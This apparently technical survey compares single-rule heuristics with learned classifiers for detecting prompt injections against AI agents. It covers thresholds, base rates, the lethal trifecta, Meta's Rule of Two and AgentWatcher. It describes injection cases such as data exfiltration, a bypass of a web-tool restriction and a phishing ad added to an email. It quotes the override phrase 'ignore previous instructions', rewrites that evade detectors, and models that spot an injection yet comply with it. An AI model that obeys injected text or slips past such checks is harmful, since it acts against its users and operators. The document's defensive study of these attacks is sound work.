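# Detecting adversarial inputs to AI agents: learned multi-feature risk classifiers versus single rules

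## Adversarial inputs to AI agents and how detectors are scored

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, uses tools to carry out a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay any of the week's invoices that are due. The model calls a tool, such as an email search or a bank's payment interface, adds the result to its working text, and picks the next step. Much of the text that tools return comes from strangers, and some of it may be an *adversarial input*, which is text or other content designed to make the agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. Developers therefore often place a *detector* in front of the agent to decide which inputs to block. A detector may apply a single rule, such as blocking any text that contains a certain phrase, or it may combine several properties of the input into one estimate of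 risk, with weights learned from examples. Which works better depends heavily on how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why agents follow the wrong instructions

An adversarial input that contains instructions is a *prompt injection*. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* describes an agent that should look up customer data and return a summary, but sends out the raw customer records after reading an attacker's text. An injection is *direct* when the user types it and *indirect* when it is in content that the agent reads for a user, such as the emails, documents and calendar invites listed in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

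The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection and often never sees the text. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million web responses for text aimed at AI systems in HTTP headers, which are fields that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. Thirty sites had put injection attempts there. Most were pranks, but an agent's tools can pass such headers straight to the model.

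The weakness arises because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence, with nothing to mark which parts the model should treat as instructions. Databases have a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as commands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting the same fix for language models. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes detectors, along with training models to rank instructions above data, as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". According to the explanation quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent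 warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text), so the weakness may never be fully mitigated.

Models do not obey every instruction they read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 13 models summarized web pages containing injections that the team had found online. Closed-source models followed the injected text in 0.6% of trials. Small open models did so in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, without the markup that would have shown that the instruction was hidden. Summarizing a page is an easy test, though, and the user's wording matters a good deal. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models that ignored instructions in headers by default. When the user asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in 7 of 9 runs.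 Khodayari and colleagues also recorded six trials in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then complied with it. A model can therefore recognize an attack without resisting it, which is one reason to put a check outside the model.

### The detector and its threshold

In the usual arrangement, which Liu (2026) describes in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector reads every tool output before it enters the agent's context, the text the model works from. If the detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. A detector can also check actions that the agent proposes. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the model or redesigning the agent. The alternatives are to train the model to ignore instructions that appear in data, or to build the system so that untrusted data never reaches the component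 that plans actions, and both require more work.

Flagging harmless output can make an agent fail its task. In one task from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard, a published detector, gives this message a score of 1.00, the highest possible. An agent behind that detector would fail the task even though there was no attack.

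Detectors use *features*, which are measurable properties of an input or its context, such as whether the text contains a given phrase, which website it came from, or whether it relates to the user's request. A *single-rule heuristic* decides using only one fixed condition. A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, here adversarial and benign. A *joint classifier* learns how several features together indicate an attack.

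Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1. This number is most useful when it is a *risk score*, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial, given its features. About a fifth of inputs with a risk score of 0.2 should turn out to be attacks. Raw classifier outputs are often far from the true probabilities, as the password message illustrates, so a developer may have to adjust them against real data before treating them as probabilities. The detector then flags every input that scores above a set *threshold*.

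The threshold has to depend on the harm an attack could do as well as its probability, because the same injected sentence can be harmless to one agent and very harmful to another. Andrews notes that the few headers with instructions to take real actions could work only on an agent able to carry them out, such as one with access to a database. A short calculation shows how to include harm separately from probability.

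Let p be the probability that an input is adversarial, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. Flagging the input is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_f. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of pC_m. Flagging is cheaper when pC_m is greater than (1 − p)C_f, which rearranges to:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%, so the detector should block even an input that is 98% likely to be harmless. For an agent that can only write summaries, a miss might be only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 20%. A threshold of 50%, the default for the detectors that Liu tested, is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

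The formula assigns zero loss to correct decisions, assumes that a flag prevents all of the harm, and requires p to be a calibrated probability. But it keeps the two questions separate, so the same classifier can serve both the summarizing agent and the paying agent if only the threshold is changed.

### Measuring detection and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The *true-positive rate*, which is what people usually mean by "detection", is the share of attacks it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is much use to a buyer without the other.

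Reporting the AUROC is a common way to avoid choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the area covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and almost all of those rates are too high for an agent that has to finish its tasks.

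Liu's measurements of PIGuard on AgentDojo show how misleading a respectable AUROC can be. The AUROC was 0.83, and at the default threshold the detector flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the benign ones. When Liu raised the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of benign outputs, detection fell to 2.1%. The test set had 585 benign outputs, so the roughly six that scored highest were enough to push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the attacks.

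Liu reports this last figure, *detection at a 1% false-positive rate*, as the main measure because a working agent sees far more benign outputs than injected ones. It slightly overstates the detectors' performance, since Liu picked each threshold on the same benign outputs used for scoring, whereas a developer has to set it in advance. The 1% here is a share of benign inputs, while the 1% in the cost calculation is the probability that a particular input is an attack.

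### What rare attacks do to the numbers

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, and 10 of them contain an injection. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The best of the fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison reached roughly that true-positive rate on AgentDojo. The counts are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
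|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign outputs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The detector raises about 108 alarms, and 8 of them are true, or 7%. This is the base-rate effect. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the many benign inputs can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Catching more attacks barely raises the share of true alarms, since a detector that caught all 10 injections would still be right in only 10 of about 110 alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share far more, to 8 of about 18.

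A detector may still be worth running even if 93% of its alarms are false. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attack costs 99, the 100 false alarms in the example cost 100, while the 8 caught attacks save 792. The benefit shrinks if a human has to review each alarm and, after many false ones, starts approving them without reading, because flagged attacks can then get through.

Khodayari and colleagues have the best published count of injections on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known injection phrases and variants. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. At that rate, the detector in the example would raise about 1,600 false alarms for every page it correctly caught. The count is a lower bound, since a phrase search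 misses unusual wording and other languages, and the archive leaves out pages behind a login. It also covers every kind of injection, including many that site owners wrote to keep AI systems from copying their content. Of the 15,387 injections the team confirmed across Common Crawl and two other sources, only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

When Google's threat intelligence team ran a similar search, most of the early hits were benign, which illustrates the base-rate effect. Many of these were research papers and security articles about prompt injection. The team also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

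An agent that reads a company's mail may encounter adversarial inputs at a quite different rate from one that browses the web. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure from the security company's own monitoring: detections of long malicious inputs approached 1% of observed prompts in May 2026, after rising about fivefold since March. The two figures do not contradict each other, because prompts are not web pages and a detection is not a confirmed attack. They suggest that operators should estimate the rate for their own traffic before choosing a threshold.

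The false-positive rate also understates how often a detector disrupts users, because it is measured per output and a task can involve many outputs. If a task involves 20 benign outputs and each has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The detector therefore stops about 18% of such tasks when there is no attack. To reduce that to 1% of tasks, the false-positive rate per output would have to fall to about 0.05%.

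This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If a detector always misflags the same kind of output, the false alarms are concentrated in a few tasks and the rest are unaffected. Liu's data allow a rough check of the assumption. Replaying 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack produced 339 tool outputs, or three to four per task. ProtectAI v1, an older detector, flagged 3.5% of outputs and would have stopped 12.4% of tasks. Its successor, v2, flagged 30.1% of outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Independent alarms at the average task length would stop about 12% and 71% of tasks, so the simple formula is a good approximation on this benchmark.

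### Static and adaptive attackers

All these rates are averages over a fixed collection of attacks. That is fair for a *static attacker*, who writes an input without regard to the detector in use. Most of the attacks Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were of this kind. They were fixed strings, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. A true-positive rate of 99% is less informative about an *adaptive attacker*, who adjusts the input to the particular detector and searches for attacks it misses. The software developer Simon Willison concludes that in security a filter with that score is "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs to steal private data only once.

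Willison's verdict is about right for an agent that protects something a capable attacker wants, but too harsh for one that mostly receives copied attack templates. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because the tests used only static attacks. The false-positive rates don't need this caveat because they were measured on benign outputs that no attacker had altered.

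## Single-rule heuristics: what they are and when one rule is enough

A single rule can apply to either the text or the agent. A *content rule* tests what the text says, for example whether a web page contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A *structural rule* limits what the agent may do, whatever the text says. For example, it might bar an agent that reads strangers' emails from sending any. In the formula above, a content rule roughly estimates p, the probability of an attack, while a structural rule reduces C_m, the harm a missed attack can do, without changing p.

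The simplest content rule is a list of phrases, which developers usually write as regular expressions, patterns that match a phrase and small variations on it. A list of a hundred phrases still works as one rule if any match is enough to block, because the detector never weighs one match against another. Another content rule sets a threshold on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, each given the tokens before it, then:

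perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. A perplexity threshold can catch strings of near-random characters, but an injection in fluent English may be no more improbable than the page around it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a method, so far only a design, that looks instead for a sudden jump in improbability partway through a document, where the attacker's text may begin.

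### The lethal trifecta

The best-known structural rule for agents concerns data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An injection that steals data needs all three, because it must reach the agent through untrusted content, obtain private data, and send that data out. If the developer removes any one of these capabilities, the theft fails however persuasive the injected text is. A detection rate provides no such guarantee, because it describes only the attacks in the test set.

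An agent can easily meet the three conditions by accident. An email tool gives the agent private data and lets any stranger send the agent text. Almost any way of making a web request can carry data out, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read issues filed by the public, open private repositories and publish changes.

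The guarantee holds only if the developer is right that a condition is absent. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a rule meant to stop Claude's web tool from sending data out. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, with one exception for links on pages it had already opened. A researcher used the exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception, which blocked that route however the attack was worded, whereas adding a missed phrase to a content rule blocks only attacks that use that phrase.

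The trifecta rule covers only data theft, even when a developer enforces it perfectly. An agent that cannot send data anywhere may still delete files or give its user a false answer. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, has the same limit. It restricts outgoing network requests, but OpenAI states that injected text can still affect the accuracy of a response. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it also removes useful functions.

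### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until detectors become reliable, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously, so a human or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

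| Pair | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A human confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms on any website | It runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins and has little private data |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | It reads only material whose authors pass a filter |

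An agent may also switch pairs during a session. It could search the open web first, then permanently turn off communication and open internal records. An injection picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the records out.

Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks, and lists misinformation in the agent's answers among the harms that remain. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider scope but objected that untrusted input plus the power to change state can do damage even without private data, though Meta's diagram marked that pair "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta researcher, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change things only in places such as a test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection,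 but it leaves the developer to decide which systems matter. For example, an attacker who could post from a company's public social media account might do real harm even though the account holds no secrets.

An attack can also stay within the permitted actions. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to email a particular person, and an injection makes the agent add a phishing advertisement to the message. A rule that the agent may email only recipients chosen by the user would not stop this, because the recipient is correct.

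The Rule of Two restricts many of the most useful agents, because they need all three properties. The invoice-paying agent from the previous section reads email from strangers, has access to a bank account and moves money. An assistant that answers a user's mail unprompted also needs all three. Under the rule, both need approval for each risky step, and Meta concedes that this works badly for background tasks.

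Human approval may also be a weak safeguard. Willison reports an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which decides on actions in the user's place, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

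In a separate evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 72 independent trials and the upper limit is about 4%. For agents that need all three properties, an automatic check this good looks like a better choice than a tired user. But these limits are estimates from one set of attacks, so someone guarding valuable data has reason to prefer removing a capability.

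### The case for a single rule

Developers can inspect a rule. When PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, the developer could not tell why from the score. If a phrase list had flagged the message, the developer could have found the responsible phrase and deleted it. A rule also needs no labelled attacks, which helps a developer whose new agent has never been attacked.

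A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same text. Munirathinam's open-source detector, prompt-shield, includes both regular expressions and a learned classifier, but Munirathinam left the classifier out of the main benchmark runs, partly because its output varied between runs and types of hardware. With regular expressions alone, anyone can reproduce the figures exactly on an ordinary computer.

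Content rules can be overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to known examples that they fail on new ones, because their writers choose phrases and thresholds with particular attacks in mind. For example, one of prompt-shield's detectors measures how sharply the writing style changes between neighboring passages and compares the result with a threshold. With this detector added, the system flagged all 30 attacks in a synthetic benchmark that Munirathinam had built knowing what the detector measured. On a second set of documents, where the attacks matched the tone of the surrounding text, the detector by itself caught none of 30. A structural rule such as the trifecta avoids this problem because nobody derived it from examples of text.

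### How far one feature can go

The classic evidence for simple rules comes from outside security. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested 1R, a program that classifies examples using a single feature. For each value of a feature, 1R predicts the most common class among the training examples with that value. It does this for every feature and keeps the one with the fewest training errors. Holte compared 1R with C4, which learns decision trees that can test a different feature at each branch. He trained both on two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

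Across 16 datasets, 1R, which uses a single feature, was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, which builds decision trees. Two datasets accounted for much of that gap, and the average difference on the other 14 was 3.1 points. On the mushroom data, 1R classified 98.4% of cases correctly, compared with 100% for C4. C4's trees tested an average of only 2.3 features per example.

In the two exceptions, 1R was far less accurate than C4, reaching 67.6% against 99.2% on a set of chess endgames and 81.0% against 97.5% on soybean diseases. Holte notes that in each of these sets only one feature had more distinct values than there were classes, which can handicap a one-feature rule, although 1R did well on several other datasets with the same property. A one-feature rule may also struggle when a feature looks useless by itself but matters a great deal in combination with others.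 Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, call the dismissal of such features a problem in most practical learning programs, and they extended 1R to deal with it. Injections seem likely to involve such features, since a request to forward a file is ordinary when the user makes it but suspicious when it appears in a restaurant review.

A small difference in accuracy can also mean a large difference in errors. On Holte's thyroid dataset, 1R scored 97.2% and C4 scored 99.1%, so 1R made about three times as many mistakes. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 95.2%. A two-point gap could determine whether a detector is usable if it reads thousands of benign outputs for each attack. In a 1994 reply to Holte, *In Defense of C4.5*, Elomaa argued on more general grounds that the small gap was still significant.

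Holte's rules were also learned from data, so they could overfit. A rule based on patients' names, for example, would classify every training record correctly but be useless for new patients. Holte deleted such features from two datasets. When 1R divided a numerical feature into intervals, nearly every interval also had to contain more than a set number (usually six) of examples from the same class.

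### When ignoring information helps

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) goes further than Holte in claiming that a method that ignores information can be more accurate than one that uses it. A standard example is take-the-best, which *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* explains using a football match. A forecaster might know each team's league position, last result and recent goals, and which team is playing at home. Take-the-best ranks these cues by how well they have predicted past matches, goes down the ranking to the first cue that favors one team, and ignores the rest.

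The reason this can work is the trade-off between bias and variance, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, apply to inference from limited data. For predictions of a quantity, the expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data because the method has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular sample. A fixed rule learns nothing, so it has no variance, but its bias may be large. A method that fits many weights has less bias and more variance.

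In ordinary linear regression with k fitted weights, n training examples and noise of variance σ², the average variance of the predictions at the training points is σ²k/n. With 8 weights and 20 examples, that is 0.4σ², and it is quite possible for a fixed rule to have a smaller squared bias than this and so do better. With 20,000 examples, the number Wang and colleagues used to train their detector, the variance falls to 0.0004σ², and a fixed rule would have to be almost unbiased to do better. Detectors are classifiers and often fit millions of weights, so these exact numbers do not apply to them, but the dependence on sample size does. A company with twenty recorded attacks on an unusual internal agent may well do better with a rule than with a classifier trained on those twenty.

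*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, a study of how chemists choose compounds, summarizes the conditions that favor heuristics: features that are largely redundant, outcomes that are hard to predict, and little evidence relative to the number of features. Some injection problems meet these conditions, but the conditions don't account for an attacker who adapts. An attacker who learns which feature a detector relies on can change or remove it, and gains more by removing it the better it predicts attacks.

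Munirathinam tested a prompt-shield detector that compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms from a fixed list. It caught 19 of 20 standard attacks, but none after Munirathinam used knowledge of the list to rewrite them. The test was small and included only attempts to override instructions, but the list is public, so a real attacker would have the same knowledge. Adaptive attackers have also beaten most learned detectors, so this result alone is not a reason to prefer a classifier.

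The argument for using a single rule holds only when the attacker cannot alter what the rule tests. Someone who writes a malicious email can change any word in it, but not whether the agent reading it has a tool for sending money.

### How phrase rules perform on injections

Munirathinam tested the regex-only version of prompt-shield, a set of 26 pattern detectors, on 8,276 attacks from three published benchmarks not used in its design. It caught 63.0% of them, and the rate varied widely by type of attack.

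| Kind of attack | Average detection | Range across test groups |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | about 99% | 95.8–100% |
| Explicit override of instructions | about 92% | 78.5–100% |
| Subtle indirect injection | about 37% | 11.7–75.4% |

Attacks of the first two kinds contain distinctive text, such as an outside web address or a demand to ignore earlier instructions. A subtle injection reads like an ordinary request and contains no such text. Munirathinam says detection of subtle injections plateaus at 35 to 45% and calls this a ceiling for any detector that reads the input. That range is wide for a plateau. The test also used only patterns, so it cannot show where the ceiling lies for a learned detector.

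Results on two other collections differed even more. The patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in LLMail-Inject, where direct commands to override instructions are common, but only 1 of 60 in a collection from the company deepset, where most attacks are paraphrased. A phrase list's detection rate on a single test mostly reflects how the people who built the test worded the attacks.

False alarms varied almost as much. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, the patterns flagged 3 of 339, or 0.9%. On the harmless half of AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, they flagged 56 of 176, or 31.8%, because legitimate administrative requests share much of their vocabulary with attacks. Loosening the rules by adding the synonym detector raised detection on the deepset collection from 1 to 14 of 60, but it also raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13,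 partly because the detector flagged harmless requests to see the instructions for something.

Phrase rules are useful against attackers who copy their wording. A list of patterns could block most of the templated injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web with little effort. But the team searched for known phrases, so its count doesn't measure what share of all injections such a list would catch.

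### AgentWatcher and the limits of the definition

AgentWatcher, the detector from Wang and colleagues, uses written rules but does not fit neatly into either category. It takes two steps to check an action the agent proposes. The first step identifies the text that most influenced the action from a language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each piece of the input bears on the output. By default it picks three short passages and keeps some of the words around each, so the next step stays short even when the agent has read a lot.

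In the second step, another language model, the monitor, receives those passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that asks for something beyond the user's task. For agents with tools, three or four more rules mostly describe what does not count. One exempts content from a source that the user named. This prevents many false alarms, but it also seems to exempt an injection inside an email that the user asked the agent to read. The monitor writes a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out any injection it found.

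On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 73% to 71%. PIGuard reduced task completion by the same amount, but 6% to 8% of attacks still succeeded. Wang and colleagues also tried six adaptive attacks on a code-completion dataset, which succeeded between 3% and 9% of the time.

AgentWatcher uses more than ten rules, so it is not a single-rule heuristic. It is also more than a set of rules, because no rule decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe the rules as references for the monitor's reasoning. An email may match both the rule about extra requests and the exemption for named sources, and the monitor has to resolve the conflict. It does so using the wording, the source, the user's task and the proposed action together, much as a joint classifier does.

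The monitor differs from a joint classifier in that its ability to weigh evidence came mostly from the language model's general training. Wang and colleagues did train it on 20,000 labelled examples, which fits the definition, but an untrained monitor did almost as well, letting through at most 2% of attacks on AgentDojo. The exact rules also mattered little. When another model wrote ten rules from scratch, attack success stayed at 1% or less and the agent completed 69% of its tasks. During training the monitor began to cite rule numbers more often, but the rule it cited may not have produced the answer. Running the monitor with no rules would better test how much they contribute.

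AgentWatcher is best understood as a learned detector that takes written instructions. It has some of the advantages of a rule, since a developer can edit the instructions, read the explanations and do without labelled data, but it doesn't guarantee that a given condition leads to a given decision.

One of AgentWatcher's false alarms came on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, where a user asked the agent to buy a pencil set. The agent's context also included an email from someone called Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and supplied a username and password to pay for it. The monitor flagged the email for requesting an unrelated purchase with someone else's account, but the request was harmless in the benchmark. The written rules don't cover how far to trust the source, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such cases can be inherently difficult to settle without knowing this.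 AgentWatcher stopped every attack on AgentDyn, and the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks.

Each check takes 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only when the agent proposes an action on a list of risky ones, such as executing shell commands or accessing credentials. That list is a single structural rule. It takes little compute and is predictable, but the monitor would never check an attack that uses only unlisted actions.

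## The argument for learning risk from several features jointly

Instead of relying on one condition, a developer can train a classifier to estimate risk from several features at once. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. No single feature separates attacks from benign inputs.
2. What one feature indicates depends on the others.
3. At any given false-positive rate, the test that catches the most attacks uses all the features together, through a quantity called the likelihood ratio.
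4. Developers have enough data to estimate that ratio.

If all four premises hold, a joint classifier should catch more attacks than a single rule that raises the same number of false alarms. The first three concern what a detector could achieve if its developer knew exactly how attacks and benign inputs differ. The fourth, which is the easiest to doubt, concerns what a developer can learn from a limited sample.

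### Whether one feature could be enough

A detector that relies on wording alone both flags harmless messages and misses attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector for email agents and categorizes a sample of its mistakes. Of the harmless prompts it flagged, 30% gave technical instructions and 26% discussed security or software platforms. In a second sample, drawn from errors in predicting which attacks would succeed, 44% were attacks the detector missed, and many of these looked like ordinary messages about meetings.

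Some features avoid false alarms. Prompt-shield can detect calls to decoy tools, which a developer adds to an agent even though no legitimate task needs them. Munirathinam treats any call to a decoy as a confirmed attack and puts the signal's *precision*, the share of alarms that are true, at 100%. But this signal misses any attack that uses only the agent's real tools.

It is harder to answer the objection that one well-chosen group of features may do nearly all the work. The email detector combines a text classifier, a set of rules, predictions of how far an attack will get, and a comparison between the email and the user's request. Hashmi and colleagues score it by F1, which is high only if the precision P and the true-positive rate R are both high:

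F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

At a strict threshold, the text classifier and rules averaged an F1 of 0.281 over five benchmarks. The full detector, which adds a comparison with the user's request and predictions of how far an attack would get, averaged 0.406. It still averaged 0.386 without the predictions, so the comparison accounts for most of the gain. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, BIPIA, where F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.73.

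The comparison still combines several features, including whether the email asks the agent to send mail, whether it supplies a recipient, and whether it requests an action that the user did not. A learned model weighs these together. The comparison also falls far short of separating attacks from harmless inputs, and the full detector caught only 2.3% of the 1,272 attacks in a benchmark from NVIDIA. The premise that no single feature is enough holds for the features developers have tried so far, but a few good features may work as well as dozens.

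### How one cue changes the meaning of another

Suppose a detector checks each tool output for two cues. Cue I is an instruction addressed to the assistant, and cue T is a request for an action the user did not ask for. A project file that tells coding assistants how to run the tests shows only I. A colleague's email asking for a new light bulb shows only T. A web page that tells the assistant to forward the user's mail shows both. The counts below are invented.

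| Cues present | Per 1,000 benign outputs | Per 1,000 injected outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I only | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| T only | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 880 | 176 |
| Neither | 795 | 20 | 0.025 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the share of injected outputs with a given combination of cues, divided by the share of benign outputs with the same combination. The odds of an attack after seeing the cues equal the odds before seeing them multiplied by this ratio.

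A rule that blocks every output with cue I catches 93% of the injections but also blocks 10.5% of the benign outputs. A rule that uses only cue T has the same rates. Requiring both cues lowers detection by five percentage points, to 88%, and reduces false alarms by 95%, to 0.5% of the benign outputs.

An output with I but not T is less likely than average to be an attack, since a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds. If one output in 1,000 contains an injection, the risk for an output with only I is about 1 in 2,000. The risk is below average because T is absent, and 93% of the injected outputs contain T. The instruction still raises the risk, since an output with neither cue has a ratio twenty times lower.

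The difference can determine whether a detector is worth running. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should block anything with a risk above 1%. At the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, an output with cue I has a risk of 0.9% if the detector does not check for T, so blocking on I alone would do more harm than good. An output with both cues has a risk of 15%, well above the threshold. The summarizing agent from the earlier example should still let that output through, because its threshold is 20%.

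A plain weighted sum of the features may be enough, without modeling how they interact. For example, a detector could give each cue one point and block at two points. Hashmi and colleagues have some evidence for this view. When they replaced their linear formula for combining signals with decision trees, which can represent interactions, mean F1 fell from 0.406 to 0.347, although the trees did better on two of the benchmarks.

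In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) hand-coded interactions between features into a score. An attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, text that imitates a system message adds 3.1, and a prompt with both gets another 2.4. A mention of research or teaching subtracts 1.2, but only if the prompt shows no sign of an override, evasion or a harmful subject. They added this score and an earlier one without interactions separately to a word-based classifier. The newer score raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 25.5% to 28.2% on prompts like those in the training set, and by less than one point on each of three other test sets.

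However, the features may already capture this dependence. A request to send €500 counts as cue T only if the user did not ask for the payment, so computing T requires comparing two texts. A detector that receives only the words of the tool output cannot make that comparison, whatever its weights. The feature that helped the email detector most was also a comparison of this kind. The premise is therefore sound, but a developer who builds the right comparison into a feature may only need to add up the feature values.

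### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is best when both classes have known distributions. Let x stand for all the feature values of an input. Let f₁(x) be the probability of x among attacks and f₀(x) its probability among benign inputs. The likelihood ratio is:

L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, no test with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher true-positive rate than the test that flags x whenever L(x) > c, where c is the value that makes the false-positive rate equal to α. If L(x) = c for some inputs, the test may have to flag a random fraction of them to reach α.

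In the proof, flagging a combination x adds f₀(x) to the false positive rate and f₁(x) to the detection rate, so L(x) is the detection gained per unit of false positives. The best rule flags the combinations with the highest ratios first and works down until it reaches the permitted false positive rate. Any other rule with the same false positive rate replaces some combinations whose ratios are above c with others whose ratios are below c, so it catches fewer attacks.

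In the two-cue example, flagging every output with both cues uses half of the 1% budget and catches 88% of the injections. Using the other half to flag a random 5% of the outputs with only cue I raises detection to 88.25%. A detector that uses only cue I can stay within the same budget only by flagging a random subset of about a tenth of the outputs that contain it, which would catch 8.9% of the injections.

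A correct risk score gives the same decisions as the likelihood ratio because, for a given base rate, the risk rises whenever the ratio does. Any other score that ranks inputs in the same order works equally well. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also implies that an extra feature can never lower the best achievable detection rate, since a test can leave it out.

The lemma assumes that attacks have a fixed distribution, but they don't. If 500 of the 880 injected outputs with both cues lost cue I, the old test would catch 38% of the injections instead of 88%. It would still be the best test at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but after other changes in the attacks it might not be. A ratio estimated from last year's attacks is therefore not guaranteed to hold for next year's. A fixed rule has the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer one.

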